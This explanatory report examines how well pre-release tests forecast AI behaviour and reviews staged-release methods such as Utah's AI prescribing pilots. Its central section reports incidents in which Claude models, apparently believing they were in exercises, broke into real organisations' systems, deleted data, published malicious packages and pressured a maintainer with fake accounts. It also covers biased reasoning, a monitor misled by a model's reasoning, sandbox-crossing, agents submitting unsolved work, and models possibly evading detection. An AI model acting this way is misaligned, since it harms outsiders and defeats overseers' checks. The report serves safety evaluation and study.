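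A larger sample does not help forecast a situation that has never occurred. When a company gives a model a new tool, no old conversation shows what users will do with it or how the model will respond. A benchmark that omits a whole group of tasks has the same problem. Williams and colleagues say their results should not be read as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

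Targeted tests can cover some of these situations. In the same month as OpenAI's replay of ordinary coding tasks, the AI Security Institute reported on Astra in simulated security challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. This rate isn't a forecast either, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. But the test gave Astra an opportunity to attack outside targets that ordinary coding sessions would rarely have created.

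### Graders and outside checks

Checking forecasts after release does not test whether the grader is accurate. If the grader misses half the cases of some behaviour in the simulation and half in real use, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true ones. Many graders for misaligned behaviour also rely on the model's written reasoning to judge what it intended.

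After reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol and incident reports from OpenAI, METR (2026) warned that if later models seemed to misbehave much less, they might have learned to evade detection. According to METR, traditional testing before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The warning applies to Astra, which received about half as many serious flags as its predecessor. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, so the monitor may have missed more. Some evidence suggests that much of the improvement is real. In tests using workplace software, the rate of bad outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra when neither had instructions about seeking confirmation.

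OpenAI ran the simulations on its own models, using its own graders and private conversations that outsiders cannot examine. The researchers disclosed corrections that made their results look worse, which is a reason to trust their account, but others still can't repeat the main analysis.

Forecasts can also be made from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but they are less accurate. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected its million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues simulated three GPT-5 models on 100,000 of them. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations, and the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised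 the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 2.5 to 3.1.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two rankings were almost identical, although Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios and WildChat mostly contains short, ordinary chats. Both rankings may reflect a model's general safety, or Petri's overall scores may depend mainly on common failures. The judge was an OpenAI model and could have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with a different OpenAI model barely changed the ranking, but both judges could share the same bias.

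WildChat is least useful for forecasting how agents will behave. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll thought most relevant to agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool did, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

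## Incidents in which models misjudged whether their environment was real

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. Unlike in the usual problem of evaluation awareness, some models mistook the real world for a test, and others assumed that anything they could reach was part of the exercise. The evaluators also misjudged the environment, which they thought was sealed.

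### The four incidents

All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular, an outside company, had built for Anthropic. The targets were fictional organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told the model it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and neither company had noticed. The instructions also didn't limit where the model could look.

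The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's products, because the exercises were meant to measure their full ability. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | Effect on real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the hidden data, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | It copied users' data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account |
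| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Its plan relied on a public software registry | It published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
| An internal research model (one run) | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into an unrelated organisation's system and downloaded files |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | It took control of an outside party's machine and read one person's private information |

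Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and disclosed them on 30 July. It missed the fourth, from January, because the review left out some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that a later scan of about 481 million transcripts had found no other case as serious. The Claude models used a connection that was already open, whereas the models in the OpenAI–Hugging Face case broke out of an isolated environment.

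### Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that a website's defences against bots resembled those on the real internet, and that publishing its package on the real registry would be a real attack and not acceptable. One step later, it decided that the internet was probably simulated. It didn't recognise the genuine authorities behind the sites' security certificates, and it took the 2026 date on the machines as a sign of staging. It never seriously reconsidered, and when security companies' scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

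To test whether the model could have read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each command output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies called 79% of the outputs real. During the incident, the model had called about 1% of them real and 72% simulated, and had not commented on whether the other 27% were real. The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies were asked directly, while the original model only volunteered remarks. But when the original model took a position, it almost always called the output simulated.

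Its answers also changed during the run. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it said they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was near zero, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. Part of the change may have come from compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary. The rate fell after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second.

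The strongest evidence comes from resampling, in which Anthropic researchers looked for causes by editing what the model had just seen and running it again from that point. When they added signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Saying this had little effect on what it did, since it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much the same as before.

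A more direct message worked better. When the output included a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated registry where it could publish the package instead.

Reminders about which systems were in scope quickly became less effective. In replays, the model never stopped without a reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when it had just read one, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to keep going also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

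The evidence doesn't establish that Mythos 5 was lying. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Tools that translate a model's activations into words also showed some signs of unspoken doubt, but these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers their results inconclusive.

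Mythos 5's explanations also misled another AI, an Anthropic monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning.

### The research model investigated and got it wrong

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, investigated the question more thoroughly. After losing its target, it wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning while testing whether the internet was real. Some evidence did suggest a simulation. For example, a well-known public storage site was missing, and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet and treated its neighbours on the network as other competitors' targets.

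Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of this evidence pointed to the real internet, while the original had judged that only 31% did. In replays of the investigation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

Later, the model saw a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the newest of the three models had behaved best, though it warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases. The replays make the stop look much less reassuring, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of those that started from the point where it had recognised the company.

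A model that rarely stops within ten actions might still stop eventually. If each block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of a stop, the chance of a stop within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%, and within 500 actions about 94%. But if a model that ignores the evidence once tends to keep ignoring it, the chance could stay close to 5.5% however long the run lasts. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

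Believing that the situation was real seems to have affected this model's behavior more than it affected Mythos 5's. The model never stopped when researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. In another set of replays, the instructions let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had no such option, since all eight of its attempts to abandon the exercise failed.

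### Opus 4.7 assumed that it had permission

Opus 4.7 judged that the company it attacked was real rather than simulated. In its reasoning, it described a real website with real users, and when researchers asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to use the system. When asked what the system was, it gave the highest probability, 47% on average, to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers.

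The model had assumed it had permission based on little more than a shared name and its ability to reach the site. When researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not. Unprompted, it raised ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

Anthropic then changed what the model saw before it acted:

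| Added before the replay | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

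The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per row. If that is right, the first two rows differ by one replay, and the zero in the last row is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The company record made no difference because Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real. It had misjudged whether it had permission, which did not depend on how convincing the website was. The notice and the note corrected that mistake, but they also included an instruction to stop. The replays therefore show that Opus 4.7 obeys a clear prohibition, but not what it would do if it had to work out for itself that nobody had agreed to the attack, and its record of almost never asking is not encouraging.

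### Operational failure or misalignment

Anthropic changed its interpretation of the incidents between July and September. In July, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had received false information about their environment and had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. Security exercises often include realistic details, so such details don't clearly prove that a target is real.

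In September, Anthropic identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

Good evidence still supports the operational explanation. A sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, and clearer instructions might have prevented some. The operator's note stopped Opus 4.7, and the offer of a way out stopped the research model. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found a similar effect in simulated exercises. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave, it acted against outside targets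 in 26 of 50 runs. Adding a line stating that anything not listed was out of scope reduced this to 4 of 49.

Different models respond differently to the same evidence, which an operational failure can't explain. Anthropic gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to acting, and sampled one more turn from each. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Opus 4.8 about 80%, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 every time. These replays are short, and the other models were continuing actions they hadn't chosen. The ranking also depended on the situation, since Opus 5 almost never held back when it continued the research model's transcript. But every model had the same environment, so at least part of the difference must come from the models.

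The misconfiguration made the harm possible, and the models' conduct helps explain why it happened. The July account best fits the research model, which reliably stopped when its reasoning began by stating that the situation was real. It fits Mythos 5 worst, because raising its stated doubts barely changed its actions. The account was wrong for Opus 4.7, which had said that the company was real.

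Training may have contributed to the bias. Many of the environments Anthropic trains Claude in are simulations, so a model could learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest while correctly noting that its environment was simulated. Anthropic looked for a root cause but didn't find a definite one.

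A version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises about respecting limits, such as impossible tasks where the right response is to accept failure, showed less biased reasoning. It averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had dropped some early exercises of this kind from Mythos 5's training because it doubted their quality and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now thinks dropping them was a mistake.

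Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a related document, but it relies only on Anthropic's August risk report and is not the independent investigation.

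### A fifth incident, with the internet switched on deliberately

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a similar incident in its own tests. In July 2026, it gave models security challenges with internet access deliberately enabled, as was its standard practice at the time. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI models* reports that models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

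Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much evidence would change the model's behaviour. They took the compaction summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Mythos 5 then either continued the task, with a simulator generating the results of its commands, or answered questions about the situation.

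After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They note that such a rule would normally appear in the main instructions, where a model might give it more weight.

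This appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous sentence stopped Mythos 5 from following its original route. The results may differ because Anthropic put its sentence in the latest output, while the institute put its additions in a long summary of earlier work. Anthropic's reminders lost much of their effect after a few turns. The two teams also replayed different incidents, so other differences could have mattered.

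Some of Mythos 5's arguments were invalid. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so it wasn't evidence for either explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model in the study.

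Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in these tests, but this may be partly because it more often suspected that researchers were testing its conduct.

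### A replication in which the models were right

Anthropic also built simulated exercises to see whether newer models would behave the same way. Each exercise could be solved only by going outside its stated scope, onto an imitation internet. Severe actions included faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software and breaking into an outside party's system. Mythos 5 took severe actions in 82% of its runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

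In every severe run, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its severe runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but said that the people it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severe actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation.

That makes the results hard to apply to real systems. Let f be the share of runs in which a model's output describes its environment as fake, and h the share of those runs in which the model then takes a severe action. If it never takes severe actions in other runs, the overall rate is f × h. The replication measures this rate in a simulation, where f should be high. Forecasting the rate on the real internet requires knowing f there.

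Suppose that Opus 5's 31% came from calling the simulation fake in 62% of runs and acting severely in half of those. If it called the real internet fake in 2% of runs and still acted severely in half of those, its rate there would be 1%. If it called the real internet fake in 60% of runs, the rate would be 30%. The same test result fits both a model that recognises simulations accurately and one that assumes a simulation whenever this is convenient. Opus 4.7 did real damage without calling its target fake, so this calculation would have missed that damage.

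The real incidents provide some information about f. Mythos 5 described the real internet as simulated for most of its run, and the research model concluded the same in 75% of replays. But each figure comes from repeated observations of a single session, and neither comes from the newer models.

The simulated rates also have problems. The auditor that ran the exercises was trying to provoke misconduct, and some of its messages may have read as if an AI had written them. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, took severe actions in only 22% of simulated runs, a lower rate than either of the newer models. Models that reasoned worse about their surroundings also did not always take severe actions more often. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning but took severe actions in 21% of runs, about a quarter of Mythos 5's rate.

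Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting a model's misconduct because it correctly recognised a simulation. Models sometimes say that they are in a simulation when they are in real use, so the researchers recommend that evaluators treat the misconduct as important evidence of misalignment. This is a sensible warning, because a model that follows a rule permitting harm in simulations could do real harm if it mistakes real use for a simulation, but it doesn't make the 31% figure a forecast.

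To measure f directly, evaluators would need either a real environment or a simulation that a careful model accepts as real, and nobody has reliably produced such a simulation. They could set up their own systems on the real internet, with staff who had agreed to take part, and count how often a model called the systems fake. The result would still leave some doubt, because the model would be wrong about the internet but right that somebody had staged the situation. The test would also require much better containment than these exercises had.

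### What can be counted

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. Before these incidents, Anthropic's audits had given no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never tested a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Researchers can also resample from the transcripts to help explain how the misconduct happened.

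The cases are much weaker evidence of how often such incidents occur. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review involved an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. In the institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The second rate is about 5,000 times the first, but it also counts failed attempts. Anthropic's total covers several models and every run in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, even if the model never looked for it. The institute's total covers one model attempting difficult challenges with internet access turned on.

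A more useful rate would divide the intrusions by the number of runs in which a model could reach the internet and couldn't finish its task any other way. Anthropic hasn't published the number of such runs. The rate would still apply only to models that were told to hack something and had their usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where neither condition holds.

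Anthropic also tested the models outside security work, on software and data tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in about 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never tried to. These tasks were simulated too, and Anthropic doesn't know how often real users set ones like them.

Reported cases can also leave out incidents that nobody noticed. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in the first three incidents, it initially reached two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion.

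## What staged release and monitoring in use can show

The AI models in Anthropic's security exercises reached real systems by accident. Developers can also test a system in its target environment on purpose, while limiting how many people it affects and what it can do. This removes many of the differences between test and target, but the limits create others, since the system has fewer users, less freedom to act and closer supervision than it will eventually have.

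### Four ways to test in the target environment

In a shadow run, engineers send each live request to both the old system and the new one, but give users only the old system's answer and store the new one's. They then investigate the disagreements, since either system may be wrong. Because nobody acts on the new answers, users face almost no risk, but the engineers don't learn what people would have done with them. A shadow run may also skip the step that fails. In the April 2026 database case, a shadow copy without permission to write to the production database would never have reached the missing column.

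A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, chosen at random. Engineers decide in advance what to measure and which results would make them stop. They compare these users with everyone else over the same period, then either raise the share or restore the old version. If the April change had included the mapping but not the migration, a canary release would have produced database errors almost immediately. If it had included neither, the service would have dropped the timing values silently, and the release would have looked healthy unless someone had counted the stored values.

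Releasing a new version to a small share of traffic reveals only common failures. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and the new version fails on one in 10,000. If it gets 1% of the traffic, engineers should expect one failure a day, and they would see none on about 37% of days. If it gets 10%, they should expect ten failures a day.

A third method is to loosen human approval as results accumulate. A person first approves every action, later reviews actions after they happen, and eventually checks only a sample. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time for each class of actions, using only evidence from that class. Under this rule, a month of editing documentation without a mistake would not justify giving an agent more freedom to alter a database.

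The last method is continuous measurement after release. The developer grades a random sample of outputs on a fixed schedule, compares the failure rate with an earlier baseline, and decides beforehand what rate will trigger a rollback. Complaints are not enough, because people may not notice a failure, as happened with the intrusions by Anthropic's models.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses images of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and can select only from preapproved treatments. It doesn't offer oral drugs or treat severe acne. Physicians' oversight loosens in stages:

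| Patients | What physicians do | Upper limit on the serious error rate if they have found none so far |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before it goes out | 3.0% |
| Up to the 500th | Review each day's decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| Later patients | Review a sample each week | Depends on the size of the sample |

(Becker's Hospital Review ends the middle stage at the 500th patient. ASCO AI in Oncology describes it as covering 500 patients, which could mean 600 in all and a limit of 0.5%.)

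If a share p of prescriptions contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in 100 independent cases would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. A run of 100 cases without a serious error therefore rules out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but it doesn't show that the rate is low. A system that made a serious error for one patient in 100 would still have about a 37% chance of making none in its first 100 patients.

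The calculation also assumes that physicians recognise every serious error. If they missed three in ten, the limit would be 4.2% instead of 3%. Their independence also matters, and one of the physicians overseeing the pilot is Nolla Health's chief medical advisor. The count has to include errors that a physician corrected before the prescription went out. Otherwise, the results would measure the AI and the physician together, which is not how the system will work later.

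Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with up to about four of the first 100 prescriptions. Many of these disagreements may be matters of preference, so someone needs to define what counts as a serious error before the results arrive.

The 3% limit applies only to the kinds of patients and treatments in those 100 cases. If ten of the patients were over 50, ten good results would rule out only error rates above about 26% for that age group. Admitting teenagers or people with severe acne, or adding oral drugs, would require new evidence. One oral drug, isotretinoin, can cause severe birth defects, a danger that treating patients with most creams would not reveal. A new version of the AI could also have a different error rate.

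The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with Nolla Health, guards against some of these changes. The company can't use its legal relief for services outside its written proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. But the patients can change without an amendment, for instance if the app becomes popular with a different age group.

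Weekly samples may be slow to reveal a change. Suppose physicians check 20 of 500 prescriptions a week and an update raises the serious error rate from 0.5% to 2%. They would have about a one in three chance of seeing an error in the first week. Over four weeks the chance would rise to about 80%, but by then about 40 patients would have received a prescription with a serious error. At the old rate, they would still have had a one in three chance of seeing an error in four weeks, so a single error would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

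A draft Utah law from November 2026 would not count most of this oversight as "meaningful review". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed provider would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reached them, and have the authority to reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or checking with too little time to judge wouldn't qualify. Only the acne pilot's first stage appears to meet this standard. Systems that prescribe without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state.

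The draft is right that a later review protects the patient less. That review can still be better evidence about the system, because by then the AI is prescribing on its own, as it will after the pilot.

### Results from an earlier pilot

Utah's earlier pilot, which began in January 2026, has produced some data. In the pilot, an AI service, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewals are sent out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. This follows Jarmak's principle, since a good record with blood-pressure drugs doesn't reduce the checks on diabetes drugs.

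Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the company's data showed more than 99% agreement with doctors when Utah announced the pilot. The company has since given a figure of 97%. If the two figures measure the same thing, which they may not, disagreement rose from under 1% to about 3%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the only published study of the system had used 500 telehealth consultations, not refills.

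From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and the case raised safety concerns. If the AI completed all 13, they would make up more than 2% of the requests it completed, but the available figures don't establish that it did. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and the law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the reported incidents carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients.

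Some errors may go unnoticed by everyone involved. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, can't be used safely without blood tests. Jaiswal and colleagues pointed out in JAMA Internal Medicine that public materials don't show that the AI has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) answers that telehealth services have long renewed prescriptions without a patient's earlier records.

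This is a reasonable argument against holding the AI to a higher standard than its competitors, but it doesn't make the errors easier to count. If the only sign of danger is in a blood test that neither the AI nor the reviewing physician sees, both will approve the renewal and the pilot will record that they agreed.

### Checks between a coding agent and production

Software companies also put checks between an AI and the people it could affect. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, published in 2025, describes a coding agent that changes thousands of software components without direct supervision. Spotify worries most about changes that pass CI but do the wrong thing, because reviewers have trouble spotting them among so many. Its process works as follows:

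1. The agent edits code in a container with limited permissions and almost no access to other systems.
2. It calls a general verification tool, which selects suitable formatting, build and test commands. The agent sees the important error messages but doesn't know how the checks work.
3. After these checks pass, a language model compares the change with the original instructions.
4. The harness runs the relevant checks again before it opens a pull request. If one fails, the pull request doesn't open.

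Spotify's language model judge rejected about a quarter of several thousand sessions, and the agent corrected itself in half of those, leaving about one session in eight rejected. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so these figures aren't error rates. Some rejections may have been mistaken, and some bad changes may have passed.

The judge usually flagged the agent for going beyond its instructions, for example by refactoring unrelated code. Such overreach is probably easier to recognise than a subtle bug. In Cuadron and Gupta's work, the models that reviewed code did little better than chance.

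Spotify's checks also had an environment mismatch because they ran only on Linux with x86 processors, but its iPhone apps must be checked on macOS and some of its back-end systems rely on ARM processors. Spotify planned to add these platforms and to let the agent respond to CI results.

Jarmak reports a more recent failure rate, from 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check showed that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. Counting each submission as a success would have been wrong more than half the time.

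Neither source reports how often changes that pass every check go on to fail in production. A company could estimate this by following a random sample of released changes and counting those that engineers later reverse or repair. The result would be a minimum, since some faults go unnoticed.

Jarmak also warns that a reviewer can record a rejection while the change goes ahead. Companies can test for this by submitting a deliberately faulty change and checking that the process stops it. Spotify's rule blocks the pull request when a check fails.

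### Official rules

The EU's AI Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation. The Act exempts much research and testing before release, but not real-world testing. Article 60 of the 2024 text sets conditions for testing high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring, education and credit, outside a regulatory sandbox. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme for trying out new technology, unlike the technical sandboxes described earlier.

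A developer must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, although a lack of reply within 30 days can count as approval. The test may normally last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. Participants must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

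An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Article 60 mainly protects participants and doesn't specify how many cases a test needs or what error rate is acceptable, so a test could comply with the law and still provide little evidence.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses three kinds of testing in ARIA, an evaluation programme it launched in 2024. Model testing checks whether a system has the abilities its developer describes. In red-teaming, people try to make the system fail. In field testing, people use it as they normally would. A system could pass the first two and still fail the third, as the trial of medical chatbots suggests. ARIA's field testers still know they are taking part in an evaluation. ARIA is a research programme, so companies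 don't have to pass it before releasing a product.

Utah's agreements can waive only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne system raises the question of whether it is a medical device that needs federal review.

### The objection to testing on the public

Live testing exposes people to the harm it is meant to measure. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend Doctronic's AI prescription pilot. One of them, quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths".

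The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was safe because a physician still approved every renewal. The AI also couldn't start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances, and the state received monthly reports and could cancel the pilot. This is a good defence of the first stage, which exposes patients to little more risk than a shadow run would, but it is weaker for the later stages, when prescriptions go out before anyone reviews them.

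A small release reduces harm mainly when failures take time to notice. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 1,000 and physicians need a week to detect it. A service with 100 patients a week will probably harm nobody in that time, while one with a million will harm about 1,000. If nobody ever detects the fault, a slow release only delays the harm.

Whether harm can be reversed depends on the system. A patient whose acne cream irritates the skin can usually stop using it and recover. Wrongly renewing a heart-failure drug could do lasting damage before anyone notices. Restoring an earlier version of a program doesn't retrieve private data that it has already leaked.

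Consent and compensation also matter. Nolla Health's agreement prohibits terms of service that limit its liability for harm from the AI's output, but Jaiswal and colleagues found that Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. In the AI Security Institute's July tests with live internet access, the people Mythos 5 targeted had not agreed to take part.

The objection is therefore strong against tests that put outsiders at risk or could cause permanent harm, and against any live test that skips a feasible shadow run. It is much weaker against tests of mild acne treatments with physician approval. Refusing all live tests wouldn't avoid the risk, because the first real users would then face an untested system, possibly all at once.

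### What live tests miss

A live test covers only the situations that arise while it is running. Like a sample of old conversations, it will usually miss very rare failures. If a system has never faced a crisis, even millions of uses without a failure provide no direct evidence of how it would behave in one. Developers can't responsibly create a real catastrophe to find out, so they have to rely on simulations and on barriers that limit the damage if the system behaves badly.

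Supervision can also change the behaviour a developer wants to measure. When a person approves every command, an agent has little opportunity to do harm, and its record shows only what it proposes under supervision. A model that can distinguish tests from deployment might also distinguish supervised stages from unsupervised ones. Random reviews help if the model can't tell which actions people will check, but they can't show what the agent would do with opportunities it has never had.

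The target environment can change after a successful test, sometimes because of the system itself. A prescription renewal relies on a diagnosis from an earlier visit. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' conditions have often changed when they return after six months. If easy renewals led people to skip visits, renewals would rely on older information and errors could increase, even if the AI stayed the same. Utah limits this risk by requiring patients to see a physician regularly. Patients might also learn which answers get them the medicine they want.

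Updates to the AI are easier to track. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they run, which would help reviewers avoid applying an old version's results to a new one. A shadow run could then reduce the retesting needed. If two versions gave the same answer in 99% of the run's cases, the new version's error rate across the whole run could be at most one percentage point higher than the old one's, and physicians could focus on the 1% where the answers differed.
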